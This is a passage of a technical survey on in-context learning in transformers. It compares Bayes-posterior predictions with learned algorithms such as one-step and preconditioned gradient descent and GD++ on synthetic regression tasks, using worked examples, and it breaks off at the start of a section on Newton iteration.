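# Predicting how in-context learners extrapolate: the learned algorithm versus the Bayes posterior

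## In-context prediction and the Bayes posterior

In-context learning is the ability of a trained sequence model to adapt its predictions to examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. For example, a language model that is given a few French words with their English translations, followed by one more French word, usually translates the last one. How this works is hard to study on real text because nobody can write down the distribution of tasks the text contains. Much of the research therefore uses small artificial problems, especially linear regression, where the experimenter chooses every distribution and can calculate the best possible prediction.

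Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, used a setup that much later work follows. For each training sequence, they drew a hidden vector w at random, drew inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and computed the labels yᵢ = w·xᵢ. The network received the prompt (x₁, y₁, ..., xₖ, yₖ, x), where the final x is an unlabeled query, and had to output w·x. Each hidden rule, here a vector w, is called a task, and the distribution the experimenter draws tasks from is called the training prior.

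The tasks and inputs came from standard Gaussian distributions in 20 dimensions, and the network was a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained on 32 million such prompts. On new tasks, its squared error divided by the dimension was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Exact least squares regression reaches zero error after 20. Recalling training tasks cannot explain the network's low error, because even the best match among the 32 million training vectors would leave an error of about 0.2.

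So training had produced some general procedure for regression. One theory holds that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference using the training prior. A rival theory holds that the network runs a particular algorithm, such as gradient descent or ridge regression, which determines its outputs on every prompt, including those that training never covered. The two theories often predict the same outputs on ordinary prompts, but their predictions differ on unusual ones.

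### Why squared error leads to the posterior mean

The Bayesian theory rests on a short piece of algebra. Write C for a whole prompt, examples and query together, and f(C) for the network's output. Training pushes down the average of (f(C) − y)² over prompts drawn from the training distribution. For any one fixed prompt,

E[(f(C) − y)² | C] = Var(y | C) + (f(C) − E[y | C])².

The network does not affect the variance term. The other term is zero exactly when f(C) = E[y | C], the average label among all training sequences that share the prompt C. Since this holds for each prompt, the predictor with the lowest possible loss always outputs that average.

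Bayes' rule enters through the hidden task. Given w, the expected label is w·x, so the conditional average equals x·E[w | examples]. The distribution of w given the examples is the posterior:

p(w | examples) ∝ p(w) × p(y₁ | x₁, w) × ... × p(yₖ | xₖ, w).

The best prediction is the average of the tasks' predictions, with each task weighted by its prior probability times its fit to the context. This rule follows from averaging the loss over sequences whose w is hidden, so nobody has to program it into the network.

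For example, suppose there are only two equally likely tasks in one dimension, w = +1 and w = −1, and labels carry Gaussian noise of variance 1. The context contains the example (x, y) = (1, 3) twice. Under w = +1, each label differs from wx by 2, so the likelihood is proportional to exp(−(4 + 4)/2) = e⁻⁴. Under w = −1, each differs by 4, which gives e⁻¹⁶. The odds are e¹² to 1 for w = +1, and the posterior mean of w is (e¹² − 1)/(e¹² + 1) = tanh(6), or about 0.99999. The Bayes prediction for the query x = 1 is therefore about 1.0, although both examples have the label 3 at that input.

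In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a general theory of trained sequence models on this argument. Instead of squared error, they used log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next symbol. The predictor that minimizes this loss is again Bayesian. It averages the predictions for all the tasks, weighting each task by its posterior probability given the symbols so far. Their example is a coin whose unknown bias is drawn uniformly. After t tosses with h heads, the Bayes prediction for heads is (h + 1)/(t + 2), so an ideal predictor needs to store only two counts. They trained a small recurrent network on such coins, and its memory states formed a lattice that closely resembled the grid of possible counts.

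A year later, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory more broadly in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They chose ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks (two-armed bandits) for which they could calculate the optimal strategy, and trained recurrent networks on episodes of 20 steps. When they gave the same observations to the network and the Bayesian solution, the outputs were almost indistinguishable. However, they state the result on the condition that the network can represent the optimal strategy and that training reaches it.

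Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied the idea to language models. In their account, a hidden concept generates each document, and a model must infer that concept to predict the text well. A prompt of separate examples ("Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian") is an odd document, since real biographies do not jump from one person's nationality to the next person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the Bayes predictor still finds the right concept as examples accumulate, provided each example adds more information about the concept than the odd format removes. The proof also assumes that the concept is in the prior and that the prompt has nonzero probability under it.

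There is good evidence that transformers can match the posterior closely when the test prompts come from the training distribution. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained one on ten-dimensional regression tasks in which the first entry of the weight vector w was either +3 or −3 and the rest were Gaussian. They recovered the w implied by the network's outputs and found it almost identical to the posterior mean at every number of examples. This test is demanding because the posterior mean blends the two groups of tasks early in the prompt and changes as examples accumulate. They also found departures from the Bayes prediction when networks generalized to kinds of function absent from training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) still describes in-context learning as Bayesian inference that is computed in advance by training and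 inherits the assumptions of the training mixture.

### Three ways to leave the training prior

An off-prior input is a context from a task or an input distribution that had zero or negligible probability in training. This covers three situations, and the posterior behaves differently in each.

Multiplying zero by any likelihood gives zero, so no amount of evidence can make the posterior select a task with zero prior probability. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) make this point in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* about language models asked to do wholly new tasks. What the posterior predicts instead depends on the noise. If the examples in the two-task case come from w = 3 with noise of variance 1, the posterior exists, and its mean after n copies of (1, 3) is tanh(3n). More evidence only concentrates the posterior on w = +1, the nearest task on the list. Without noise, neither task could have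 produced the label 3, so both likelihoods are zero, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero, and the posterior is undefined.

This second outcome can occur in an ordinary experiment. Garg and colleagues trained their network on noiseless labels and then tested it on noisy ones. With more than 20 noisy examples in 20 dimensions, no vector w fits them all exactly, so the posterior under the training prior does not exist. The network still produced outputs, and its error closely followed that of least squares except near 20 examples. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) point out in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that if we assume a little noise and let it shrink to zero, the posterior mean tends to least squares. This limit allows a Bayesian description, but the assumed noise was not part of the training distribution.

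Now suppose the new task is very improbable under the prior but not impossible. The posterior is then well defined and eventually converges on the right task. For example, add w = 3 to the two-task prior with probability one in a million. Each example (1, 3) multiplies the odds of w = 3 against w = +1 by e², about 7.4. The posterior mean is still close to 1 after two examples, but it reaches about 2.4 after seven and 2.998 after ten. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves more generally that whenever the true task has positive prior probability, the posterior concentrates on it as examples accumulate, at a rate that depends on the prior. The exact posterior therefore behaves very differently when the prior probability is one in a million than when it is zero, but it is doubtful that a trained network does. Tong and colleagues remark that an association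 that is possible but extremely rare in training may be effectively absent for the learned model.

In the remaining case, the distribution of the inputs x changes while the relation between x and y stays the same. In regression, the experimenter draws x independently of w, so the distribution of x cancels out of the posterior. The Bayes formula is therefore unchanged whether the inputs are small, large or confined to a few directions. This assumes that y = w·x plus noise still holds for inputs outside the training range, which training data cannot establish. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) distinguishes a change that affects all the inputs from one that affects only the query.

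Tests by Garg and colleagues show why changes to the task should be considered separately from changes to the inputs. They tripled the length of w in one test and tripled the inputs in another. Both changes triple the labels, and in both tests the posterior mean would be exactly right after 40 noiseless examples. The network's error was 0.028 with the longer w and 0.58 with the larger inputs. When they instead shrank each to a third, the errors differed by a larger factor, at 0.0012 for w and 0.30 for the inputs. A network that computed the posterior mean everywhere would not show these differences.

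### What the training loss cannot determine

Such departures do not contradict the algebra, because the loss is an average over the training distribution. Changing the network's outputs on a set of prompts that has probability zero under that distribution does not change the loss. The predictor with the lowest loss is therefore unique only where the training distribution has mass. A network that outputs the posterior mean on every training prompt can output anything on other prompts and still be optimal.

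The constraint is weak for rare prompts. If a network answers 1 where it should answer 3 on a task with probability one in a million, the error adds four millionths to its average loss, while label noise contributes 1. In a training run as long as that of Garg and colleagues, about 32 of the 32 million prompts would come from this task. It would be surprising if so little training pressure shaped the network's behavior on this task, unless something else already favored the right answer.

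The founders of the Bayesian theory recognized that a trained network may not match the Bayes predictor on inputs unlike its training data. Ortega and colleagues assume agreement only for the most probable sequences, and note that accuracy on combinations of input and memory state that never occurred in training depends on how the network generalizes. Tong and colleagues are more explicit about this limit. They prove that enough demonstrations can identify a familiar task even when the prompt contains an instruction that training never paired with that task. But the proof has to assume a particular extension of the model's scores to the new instruction, and they say that the training distribution does not determine the value of this extension.

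An experiment by Xie and colleagues supports this. On their synthetic language data, larger models learned better from in-context examples than smaller ones with the same training loss. The prompts were improbable as documents, so models with equal loss could still differ on them.

Any part of extrapolation that the Bayes posterior leaves undetermined must depend on the network and its training, meaning the architecture, starting weights and optimizer. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied how much of a sphere the training vectors w covered, from a cap around one point to the whole surface. With caps of up to about 120 degrees, transformers handled new tasks inside the cap but failed outside it. With wider caps, they succeeded outside as well. The prior gave tasks outside the cap zero probability in both cases, so this alone cannot explain why only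 the networks trained on wider caps extrapolated.

### Four procedures on one context

The rival theory uses a learned algorithm to predict how the network extrapolates. If the network applies a fixed procedure to the numbers in the context, it can apply the same procedure to contexts that never appeared in training. Three standard regression procedures recur in this research.

Least squares picks the vector w that minimizes the summed squared error Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² on the context. If many vectors fit perfectly, as happens with fewer examples than dimensions, the usual convention takes the shortest. Ridge regression minimizes the same sum plus a penalty λ‖w‖² on the length of w. With the inputs stacked as rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, its solution is

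w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

and setting λ = 0 gives back least squares whenever the inverse exists.

One gradient step avoids the matrix inverse. Start from w = 0 and move against the gradient of half the mean squared error, with a step size (or rate) η. The result is

w = η × (1/k) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

which is just an average of the inputs weighted by their labels. Repeating the step brings w closer to least squares if the rate is small enough, and a Newton iteration gets there much faster by approximating the inverse itself.

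Ridge regression can also be derived from a Bayesian model. If the entries of w are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ², and the noise has variance σ², then the posterior mean is the ridge solution with λ = σ²/τ². Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on tasks with different values of both variances, and each time the best-fitting penalty was σ²/τ². This result supports the Bayesian theory and the algorithmic theory equally well, because on Gaussian tasks the posterior mean and the ridge solution are the same function.

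With the two-task prior, least squares, ridge regression, one gradient step and the posterior mean all give different estimates. The context was (1, 3), (1, 3), so Σxy = 6 and Σx² = 2. Least squares gives 6/2 = 3.0. Ridge regression with penalty 1 gives 6/(2 + 1) = 2.0. The mean of xy is 3, so one gradient step with rate 0.8 gives 2.4. The posterior mean, as calculated above, is 1.0. It is the two-task case of a formula that Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) state for any finite list of tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Their networks moved away from this formula and toward ridge regression once the list was long enough.

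Other contexts spread the four predictions further. All the entries below are for the query x = 1.

| Context | Posterior mean | Ridge, penalty 1 | One gradient step, rate 0.8 | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) twice | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| (1, 3) ten times | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| (2, 6) twice | 1.0 | 2.7 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| (1, 30) twice | 1.0 | 20 | 24 | 30 |

The top row alone can't distinguish ridge regression from a gradient step, because ridge regression with a penalty of 0.5 also gives 2.4 there. Ten copies of the example separate them, because ridge regression moves toward 3 as examples accumulate, while the gradient step depends only on their average. Larger inputs separate them much more. The pairs (2, 6) lie on the same line as (1, 3), so least squares is unaffected, but a step size that suits inputs of size 1 is far too large for inputs of size 2, and the gradient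 step overshoots to 9.6.

The training loss also constrains some rows more than others. If every training input were 1, noise alone would put both labels at 3 or above in about one in 4,000 two-example prompts. A long training run would include thousands of these prompts, which would pull the network toward the Bayes answer of 1.0. Two labels of 30 would in practice never occur, so the loss would not favor 1.0 over 20, 24 or 30, and a network trained to near-perfection on the two tasks could output any of them.

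The thesis to be tested is that we can predict which of these numbers the network will output if we know which computation it performs on its context, but not from the training prior and the loss alone. The thesis is empty unless we can identify that computation without using the outputs we want to predict, for instance from the network's weights or its behavior on ordinary prompts. Even close agreement with ridge regression on Gaussian tasks does not identify it, because too many different procedures agree on those tasks.

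## One linear attention layer as one step of gradient descent

Researchers understand in-context learning best in networks with a single attention layer and no softmax. They can write down the weights of such a network, and the weights determine its output on every prompt, including prompts left out of training.

In this setup, each context example is one vector (xᵢ, yᵢ), called a token. The last token, (x, 0), holds the unlabeled query and a zero where its label would go. An attention layer multiplies every token e by three learned matrices to get a key W_K e, a query vector W_Q e and a value W_V e. The dot product of one token's key with another token's query vector is a score, and the layer adds up the values using these scores as weights. A standard transformer first passes the scores through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Linear attention skips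 this step, so it updates the last token as follows:

(x, 0) ← (x, 0) + P Σ sᵢ W_V eᵢ, with scores sᵢ = (W_K eᵢ)·(W_Q (x, 0)).

The sum runs over the k context examples, and P is one more learned matrix.

### Weights that take a gradient step

The explicit weights that turn this update into a gradient step come from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They choose W_K and W_Q to keep the x part of a token and erase the y part, so the score of example i is the dot product xᵢ·x. They choose W_V to erase the x part and reverse the sign of the label, which gives the value (0, −yᵢ). Finally, P multiplies everything by η/k. The last entry of the query token therefore changes from 0 to −(η/k) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). Reversing its sign gives the prediction

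ŷ = x · [η × (1/k) Σ yᵢxᵢ].

One gradient step from w = 0 with step size η produces exactly the vector in brackets. The network can make the same prediction without storing this vector, by adding up the labels, each weighted by how well its input aligns with the query.

For example, with the context (1, 3), (1, 3), the query x = 1 and the rate 0.8, both scores are 1 and both values are −3, so their products sum to −6. Multiplying by 0.8/2 gives −2.4, and reversing the sign gives 2.4, the gradient-step prediction calculated earlier. For the context (2, 6), (2, 6) and the same query, both scores are 2 and both values are −6, so the same weights output 9.6.

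The construction can also start from a nonzero vector w₀ if the value is w₀·xᵢ − yᵢ instead of −yᵢ. Von Oswald and colleagues found that layers with small initial weights learned to start from about zero. The layer also updates the context tokens, replacing each label with its residual after the step, so later layers can take further steps.

### What training finds

The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. Which weights training should produce depends partly on what the layer can compute. Multiplying out the update shows that, for any weights, the context affects the prediction only through the averages of xᵢxᵢᵀ, yᵢxᵢ and yᵢ². Least squares requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs, which a single linear attention layer cannot do.

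Suppose that w and −w are equally likely in training and that labels carry no noise. Reversing w reverses the correct answer, but of the three averages only that of yᵢxᵢ reverses with it. Terms that contain the other two can only add error, so the best layer has the form

ŷ = xᵀB × (1/k) Σ yᵢxᵢ

for some matrix B. This is a preconditioned gradient step. The matrix B, the preconditioner, replaces the single rate η and can rescale the step differently in different directions.

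The best B is easy to find when the inputs are standard Gaussian in d dimensions and the average of wwᵀ is the identity matrix. By symmetry, B is then a number b times the identity. If the training contexts contain N examples each, the squared error divided by the variance of the labels is

b²(1 + (d + 1)/N) − 2b + 1,

which is smallest at b = 1/(1 + (d + 1)/N). With ten examples in ten dimensions, b is about 0.48 and the relative error is 0.52. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior mean would make no error at all here, because ten independent noiseless examples determine w. The best possible layer is therefore far from the Bayes prediction even on its own training distribution. Longer contexts narrow the gap: the relative error falls to about 10% with 100 examples and 1% with 1,000.

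Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved the general version for Gaussian inputs with any covariance matrix Λ and a standard Gaussian prior on w. The training loss has a global minimum at B = Γ⁻¹, where

Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N) I

and tr Λ is the sum of the input variances. When the training contexts are long, Γ is close to Λ, and the step corrects almost completely for the different variances. Shorter contexts give the trace term more weight, and Ahn and colleagues compare this term to a regularizer. Take two directions with variances 1 and 0.1, and let N = 20. On a very long test context, a plain gradient step with rate 1 would recover 100% of w in the first direction but 10% in the second. The optimal preconditioned step recovers about 90% and 63%.

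The loss is not convex in the weights, so training could in principle stop somewhere other than a global minimum. Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to a global minimum with the same Γ⁻¹. Their proof assumes an unlimited supply of prompts and initial weights that are small enough and have a particular balanced form.

The best B depends on the prior only through the average of wwᵀ, because the squared error of a layer of this form is quadratic in w. Two priors with the same average wwᵀ therefore give the same layer, even if their posteriors are very different.

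The two-task prior makes the difference concrete. Let w be +1 or −1 with noise of variance 1, and train the layer on two-example contexts in which every input is 1. The average label is then w plus noise of variance 1/2, and the best multiplier is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. A Gaussian prior with variance 1 would give the same number. The resulting predictions for the query x = 1 are:

| Context | Posterior mean, two-task prior | Optimal linear attention layer |
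|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) twice | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| (1, 3) ten times | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| (2, 6) twice | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| (1, 30) twice | 1.0 | 20 |

A long training run would move a flexible network toward 1.0 in the top row. Linear attention cannot learn this, because lowering the multiplier to suit such rare contexts would raise the error on the much more common ones. The architecture therefore determines the network's output here on rare prompts as well as impossible ones.

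### Tests on trained layers

The proofs assume idealized training. Von Oswald and colleagues tested what an ordinary optimizer produces by training a single linear attention layer on noiseless regression in ten dimensions, with ten examples per context. They drew the inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and the vectors w, which they call teachers, from a standard Gaussian. Every training step used new tasks. For comparison, they built a second layer from the constructed weights, leaving only the learning rate free, and tuned it on 10,000 tasks.

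The two layers had the same loss on 10,000 validation tasks. For each context, the experimenters also extracted the vector that each layer in effect multiplies by the query, and the two vectors were almost perfectly aligned.

Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. Many sets of weights compute the same function, because doubling one matrix product and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. After they corrected for this with a single scale factor, the trained matrices looked the same as the constructed ones. Averaging the two sets of weights gave a third layer with the same loss. These results are stronger evidence that the trained layer implements a step of gradient descent than matching outputs alone.

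The experimenters next tested both layers outside their training distribution by scaling either the range of the inputs or the teacher w, without retuning the learning rate. The trained layer and the gradient step again had equal losses. They also behaved very similarly when the inputs came from a mixture of normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, none of which had appeared in training.

Both did badly on large inputs, as the formula for the gradient step implies. In this setup, doubling w multiplies both the expected squared error and the variance of the labels by 4. Doubling the inputs instead multiplies the error by about 41, which makes it five times the variance of the labels, so always predicting zero would give a smaller error.

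They also applied the trained layer many times in a row, although it was trained for a single use. Its predictions quickly diverged, as did those of repeated gradient steps at the tuned learning rate. When they damped every update to 0.75 of its size, both procedures steadily reduced the loss for 50 steps. The likely reason is that the best learning rate for a single step is too large to repeat. Repeated steps diverge whenever the learning rate times the largest eigenvalue of the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ exceeds 2, and some contexts will exceed this limit. With other amounts of damping, gradient descent was slightly more robust than the trained layer.

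Small differences between the trained weights and the ideal ones can make the formula unreliable when labels are large. Suppose training leaves a weight of 0.001 on the average of yᵢ², where the ideal weight is zero. This term would be negligible with labels around 1 but about as large as the correct term with labels around 1,000, because it grows with the square of the labels. In the proof by Zhang and colleagues, gradient flow keeps such weights at exactly zero, but a finite training run may not.

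Even so, the algorithmic theory is testable in this case because the experimenters identified the computation from the weights and from ordinary tasks. That computation then correctly predicted the model's errors on other inputs.

### Rescaled tasks, inputs and contexts

The formula ŷ = xᵀΓ⁻¹ × (1/k) Σ yᵢxᵢ also makes it possible to derive the layer's response to each kind of off-prior input.

The formula is linear in the labels, so multiplying w by c multiplies every label and the prediction by c. The layer's relative error therefore does not depend on the length of w, even if that length was improbable in training. The posterior mean under a Gaussian prior without noise scales in the same way, so this result does not favor either theory. Under the two-task prior, however, the posterior mean could never exceed 1.

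The labels need not come from a linear rule. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the inputs keep their training distribution, and the training and test contexts are long, the layer's error approaches that of the best linear predictor for the new data. For example, let x be a standard Gaussian number and let y = x³. The average of yx is then the average of x⁴, which is 3, so the layer predicts 3x, the line that fits the cubic with the smallest squared error. The exact posterior under noiseless linear training is undefined for these labels.

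Changing the inputs has a very different effect. If we double every xᵢ and keep w the same, each label yᵢ = w·xᵢ also doubles, so the average of yᵢxᵢ becomes four times as large. But Γ⁻¹ is fixed in the weights and still corrects for the old variance. With long contexts, the layer's estimate is therefore about 4w, while the noiseless posterior mean still recovers w. Multiplying the inputs by c makes the layer's estimate wrong by a factor of c². Halving them gives about w/4, and tripling them gives about 9w, which makes the squared error 64 times the variance of the labels. The GPT-2-style network of Garg and colleagues had an error of only 0.58 with tripled inputs, so it cannot have been taking this one step.

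Training on inputs of many different sizes does not solve the problem for this architecture. Zhang and colleagues drew a new variance λ for each input direction in every training prompt, from an exponential distribution with mean 1. In the limit of long contexts, the optimal multiplier is the average of λ² divided by the average of λ³, which is 2/6 = 1/3. The layer then recovers a fraction λ/3 of w in a direction with variance λ. This is correct only when λ is 3, and on average it is a third of the correct answer. The multiplier is low because overshooting in a high-variance direction adds much more error than undershooting in a low-variance one. More diverse training changes the multiplier, but the layer still uses the same one for every prompt, whereas least squares calculates a new correction from each context. This training did help GPT-2-style transformers, although they still performed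 worse than least squares at the largest input scale.

Changing only the query causes no such distortion in the formula. The prediction is linear in x, so doubling the query doubles the prediction. If the training inputs had equal variance in every direction, the prediction is zero for a query perpendicular to all the context inputs. The posterior mean under a standard Gaussian prior is also zero there, because the examples contain no information about that direction.

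A test context can also be longer than any in training. As the number of test examples grows, the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ approaches Λ, and the layer's estimate approaches Γ⁻¹Λw. This differs from w because Γ still contains the correction for short training contexts. With 20 dimensions and 40 examples per training context, the estimate settles at about 0.66w, however long the test context is. The noiseless posterior mean is exact after 20 examples. Zhang and colleagues split the layer's error into two parts. One shrinks like 1/k as the test context length k grows, and the other shrinks like 1/N² only as the training context length N grows.

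The same sensitivity to scale follows for at least one kind of data whose examples are not independent. In *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026) studied sequences of noisy measurements z₁, z₂, … of a hidden state that changes according to a random linear rule. They proved that when each token pairs a measurement with the next one, the optimal linear attention layer again takes one gradient step. The step starts from a = 0 and fits the coefficient a in the rule zₜ₊₁ ≈ a zₜ, so the fitted coefficient is proportional to the average of zₜzₜ₊₁. If we double all the measurements, the coefficient becomes four times as large and the predicted next measurement eight times as large. The prediction of the Kalman filter, the optimal predictor when the system's parameters are known, would only double.

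### One altered example

In this formula, the prediction is an average of k terms, one for each example, and nothing limits the size of any term, so someone who controls one example can choose the output. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* for the layer that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, with standard Gaussian inputs. For any prompt and any target number, replacing any one example with a suitable pair (x′, y′) makes the output equal the target.

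The proof solves one linear equation. The altered example contributes y′ × xᵀBx′/k to the prediction, the other examples contribute a fixed amount, and the attacker chooses y′ so that the total equals the target. This works whenever xᵀBx′ is nonzero, which happens with probability one if x′ is an ordinary random input. The attacker can also fix any nonzero label y′ and solve for x′. The result holds throughout training because the form of the prediction doesn't change.

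In the two-task example, the trained layer outputs two thirds of the average of yᵢxᵢ. If the context is (1, 3), (1, 3), an attacker can force the output to 100 by changing one label from 3 to 297. If the context has ten copies of (1, 3), the new label has to be 1,473. A longer context makes the required label more extreme but does not prevent the attack. The posterior mean under the two-task prior would stay between −1 and 1 whatever the attacker did.

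Anwar and colleagues note that least squares has a similar vulnerability because it is also linear in the labels. The same is true of ridge regression, which gives the posterior mean for Gaussian tasks with noise. The theorem therefore distinguishes the layer from the posterior only when the prior limits the size of w. The details of an attack are more informative because they depend on B. Altered examples calculated from this formula steered trained linear layers to the chosen targets, but not GPT-2-style transformers.

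### New directions between the training tasks

So far, the excluded tasks differed from the training tasks mainly in size. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, studied excluded tasks that lie in new directions. In one training distribution, every w lies in a single r-dimensional subspace, that is, every w is a combination of r fixed directions. In another, half of the training vectors lie in that subspace and half in a second subspace perpendicular to it. The test vectors come from a third subspace, tilted from the first toward the second by an angle θ. At any angle strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, both training distributions give these test tasks zero probability.

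Kwon and colleagues proved that, at every angle θ, the error of a linear attention layer trained on both subspaces approaches the unavoidable label noise σ² as contexts get longer. A layer trained on one subspace has error r sin²θ + σ² even with unlimited context. With r = 5 and no noise, this error is 2.5 at 45 degrees and 5 at 90 degrees, where the layer does no better than always predicting zero.

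Both results follow from how the prior enters the formula. In the limit of long contexts, B becomes a projection that keeps the part of w in the span of the training tasks and removes the rest. The span of two subspaces contains every sum of a vector from one and a vector from the other, including all the tilted test vectors. The average of wwᵀ over the two subspaces is the same as for a Gaussian prior with variance 1/2 in every direction of the combined space. The optimal layer is therefore the same whether or not training included the mixed directions.

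The contexts have to be long. With r = 5 and no noise, the theorem guarantees an error below 0.1, or 2% of the variance of the labels, once the training contexts have about 540 examples and the test contexts have at least as many.

Only the result for two training subspaces separates the two theories. The comparison assumes a little label noise, so that the posterior exists. When the training tasks come from one subspace, the posterior mean in a long context converges to the projection of w onto that subspace and makes the same error as the layer, so the Bayesian theory also predicts the layer's failure to generalize. When they come from two subspaces, the posterior concentrates on the one that fits better, and its error above the noise is the smaller of r sin²θ and r cos²θ. At 45 degrees with r = 5 this is 2.5, while the layer's error above the noise tends to zero. The layer is more accurate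 than the posterior mean here because the test tasks violate the prior.

Kwon and colleagues repeated the experiment with a six-layer GPT-2-style transformer in 20 dimensions, with r = 5 and contexts of 150 noiseless examples, and found the same pattern. The transformer's error fell nearly to zero at all angles after training on two subspaces, and matched the linear layer's error after training on one. The pattern also appeared with nonlinear functions. A transformer trained on multiples of three different cosine waves, one wave per prompt, could predict unseen blends of them, but a transformer trained on only one of the waves could not.

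The posterior under the training prior is hard to reconcile with these results. For technical reasons, the experimenters added a variance of 0.00001 in every direction, so the test tasks were extremely improbable in training but not impossible. With noiseless labels, the exact posterior would identify w after 20 examples in both experiments, yet the transformer failed in one. If we instead treat the added variance as zero and assume a little noise, the posterior fails at intermediate angles in both experiments, yet the transformer succeeded in one. A Gaussian prior over the whole span of the training tasks would account for both outcomes, but the training tasks in the two-subspace experiment did not come from that distribution.

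## Deeper models as repeated gradient or Newton steps

A single linear attention layer cannot compute least squares, but a stack of layers can approach it. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, each layer replaces the context labels with their residuals. A second layer with the same weights takes a gradient step on these residuals and adds the result to the first prediction, which is exactly what a second step of gradient descent would do.

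With the context (1, 3), (1, 3), the query x = 1 and the rate 0.8, the first layer predicts 2.4 and leaves residuals of 0.6. The second layer adds 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which gives 2.88, and the third brings the prediction to 2.976. Each step multiplies the remaining error along an eigenvector of the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the rate and λ is the eigenvalue. In this example λ is 1 and the factor is 0.2. For the context (2, 6), (2, 6), λ is 4 and the factor is −2.2, so the three predictions for the same query are 9.6, −11.5 and 34.9. Extra layers of this kind improve predictions on ordinary inputs but worsen them on large ones.

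### GD++: changing the inputs between steps

When von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention models with several layers, the models generally outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps, even at the best learning rate. The likely reason is that a layer can update the inputs as well as the labels. Let S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, summed over the context. In the algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++, each layer takes a gradient step and also changes every input, including the query:

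x ← (I − γS)x.

The next layer takes its gradient step with the new inputs. Here S is XXᵀ, where the columns of X are the inputs. Because the query changes in the same way as the context inputs, the labels are still a linear function of the inputs, but with a different weight vector.

GD++ helps when S has eigenvalues of very different sizes. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate, so gradient descent makes little progress in the direction of the smallest. GD++ turns each eigenvalue λ of S into λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.5, an eigenvalue of 1 becomes 0.25, while an eigenvalue of 0.01 becomes 0.0099. The condition number (the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest) falls from 100 to about 25, and the next gradient step can be about four times as large without diverging.

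For a two-layer model that uses the same weights in both layers, GD++ has only two free parameters, η and γ. With both tuned on ordinary tasks, GD++ matched the trained model's loss, and the two weight vectors aligned almost perfectly. The losses also stayed close for rescaled inputs, rescaled w, and input distributions absent from training. This is good evidence that GD++ describes the model's computation, because two parameters fitted on ordinary tasks leave little room to adjust the predictions elsewhere.

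Matching a five-layer model with separate weights in each layer requires tuning ten numbers. The match was again almost perfect on ordinary tasks but weaker far from the training distribution. The experimenters also clipped every token value to between −10 and 10 after each layer, both in the trained model and in GD++. Clipping makes both losses level off on large inputs, so agreement there is weaker evidence that the two use the same algorithm.

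The values of γ suggest that GD++, which improves conditioning on ordinary contexts, makes it worse on large inputs. In a two-layer model trained on contexts of 25 examples, γ was 0.099, and the largest eigenvalue of S across 10,000 contexts was 7.7. GD++ reduces such an eigenvalue to about 0.4. Doubling the magnitude of the inputs raises the eigenvalue to 31, and GD++ then increases it to about 130.

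### Critical points for L layers

Ahn and colleagues studied which of these algorithms the training loss favors. They first restricted the weights so that layers change the labels but not the inputs. A network of this form with L layers computes exactly L steps of

w ← w − A_ℓ ∇R(w),

where R is half the mean squared error on the context and A_ℓ is the preconditioner in layer ℓ. They drew inputs with covariance Σ and vectors w with covariance Σ⁻¹, so that every direction contributes equally to the labels.

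Their theorem shows that the networks with A_ℓ = a_ℓΣ⁻¹, for some numbers a_ℓ, include approximate critical points, where the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights is as close to zero as we like. A second theorem covers layers that also change the inputs. It shows that such points exist among networks that combine the same preconditioners with an input transformation. If Σ is the identity, these networks run GD++.

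A critical point need not be a minimum, and Ahn and colleagues showed that this loss can have several critical points. They did not prove that training reaches the ones described in their theorems, but it did in their experiments. Three-layer networks trained on five-dimensional problems ended with a loss near zero and preconditioners close to multiples of Σ⁻¹. When the layers could also change the inputs, the gradient steps grew from the first layer to the last, which makes sense if each layer leaves better-conditioned inputs for the next.

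A preconditioner fixed at Σ⁻¹ can fail on inputs that are easier than the training inputs. In these experiments, the training inputs had variance 0.0625 in one direction, so Σ⁻¹ multiplies steps in that direction by 16. If a_ℓ is 1, each layer multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − 16 = −15 on a long test context with variance 1 in every direction. Plain gradient descent with rate 1 would almost solve this problem in one step, and the noiseless posterior mean would recover w exactly.

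### The Newton iteration

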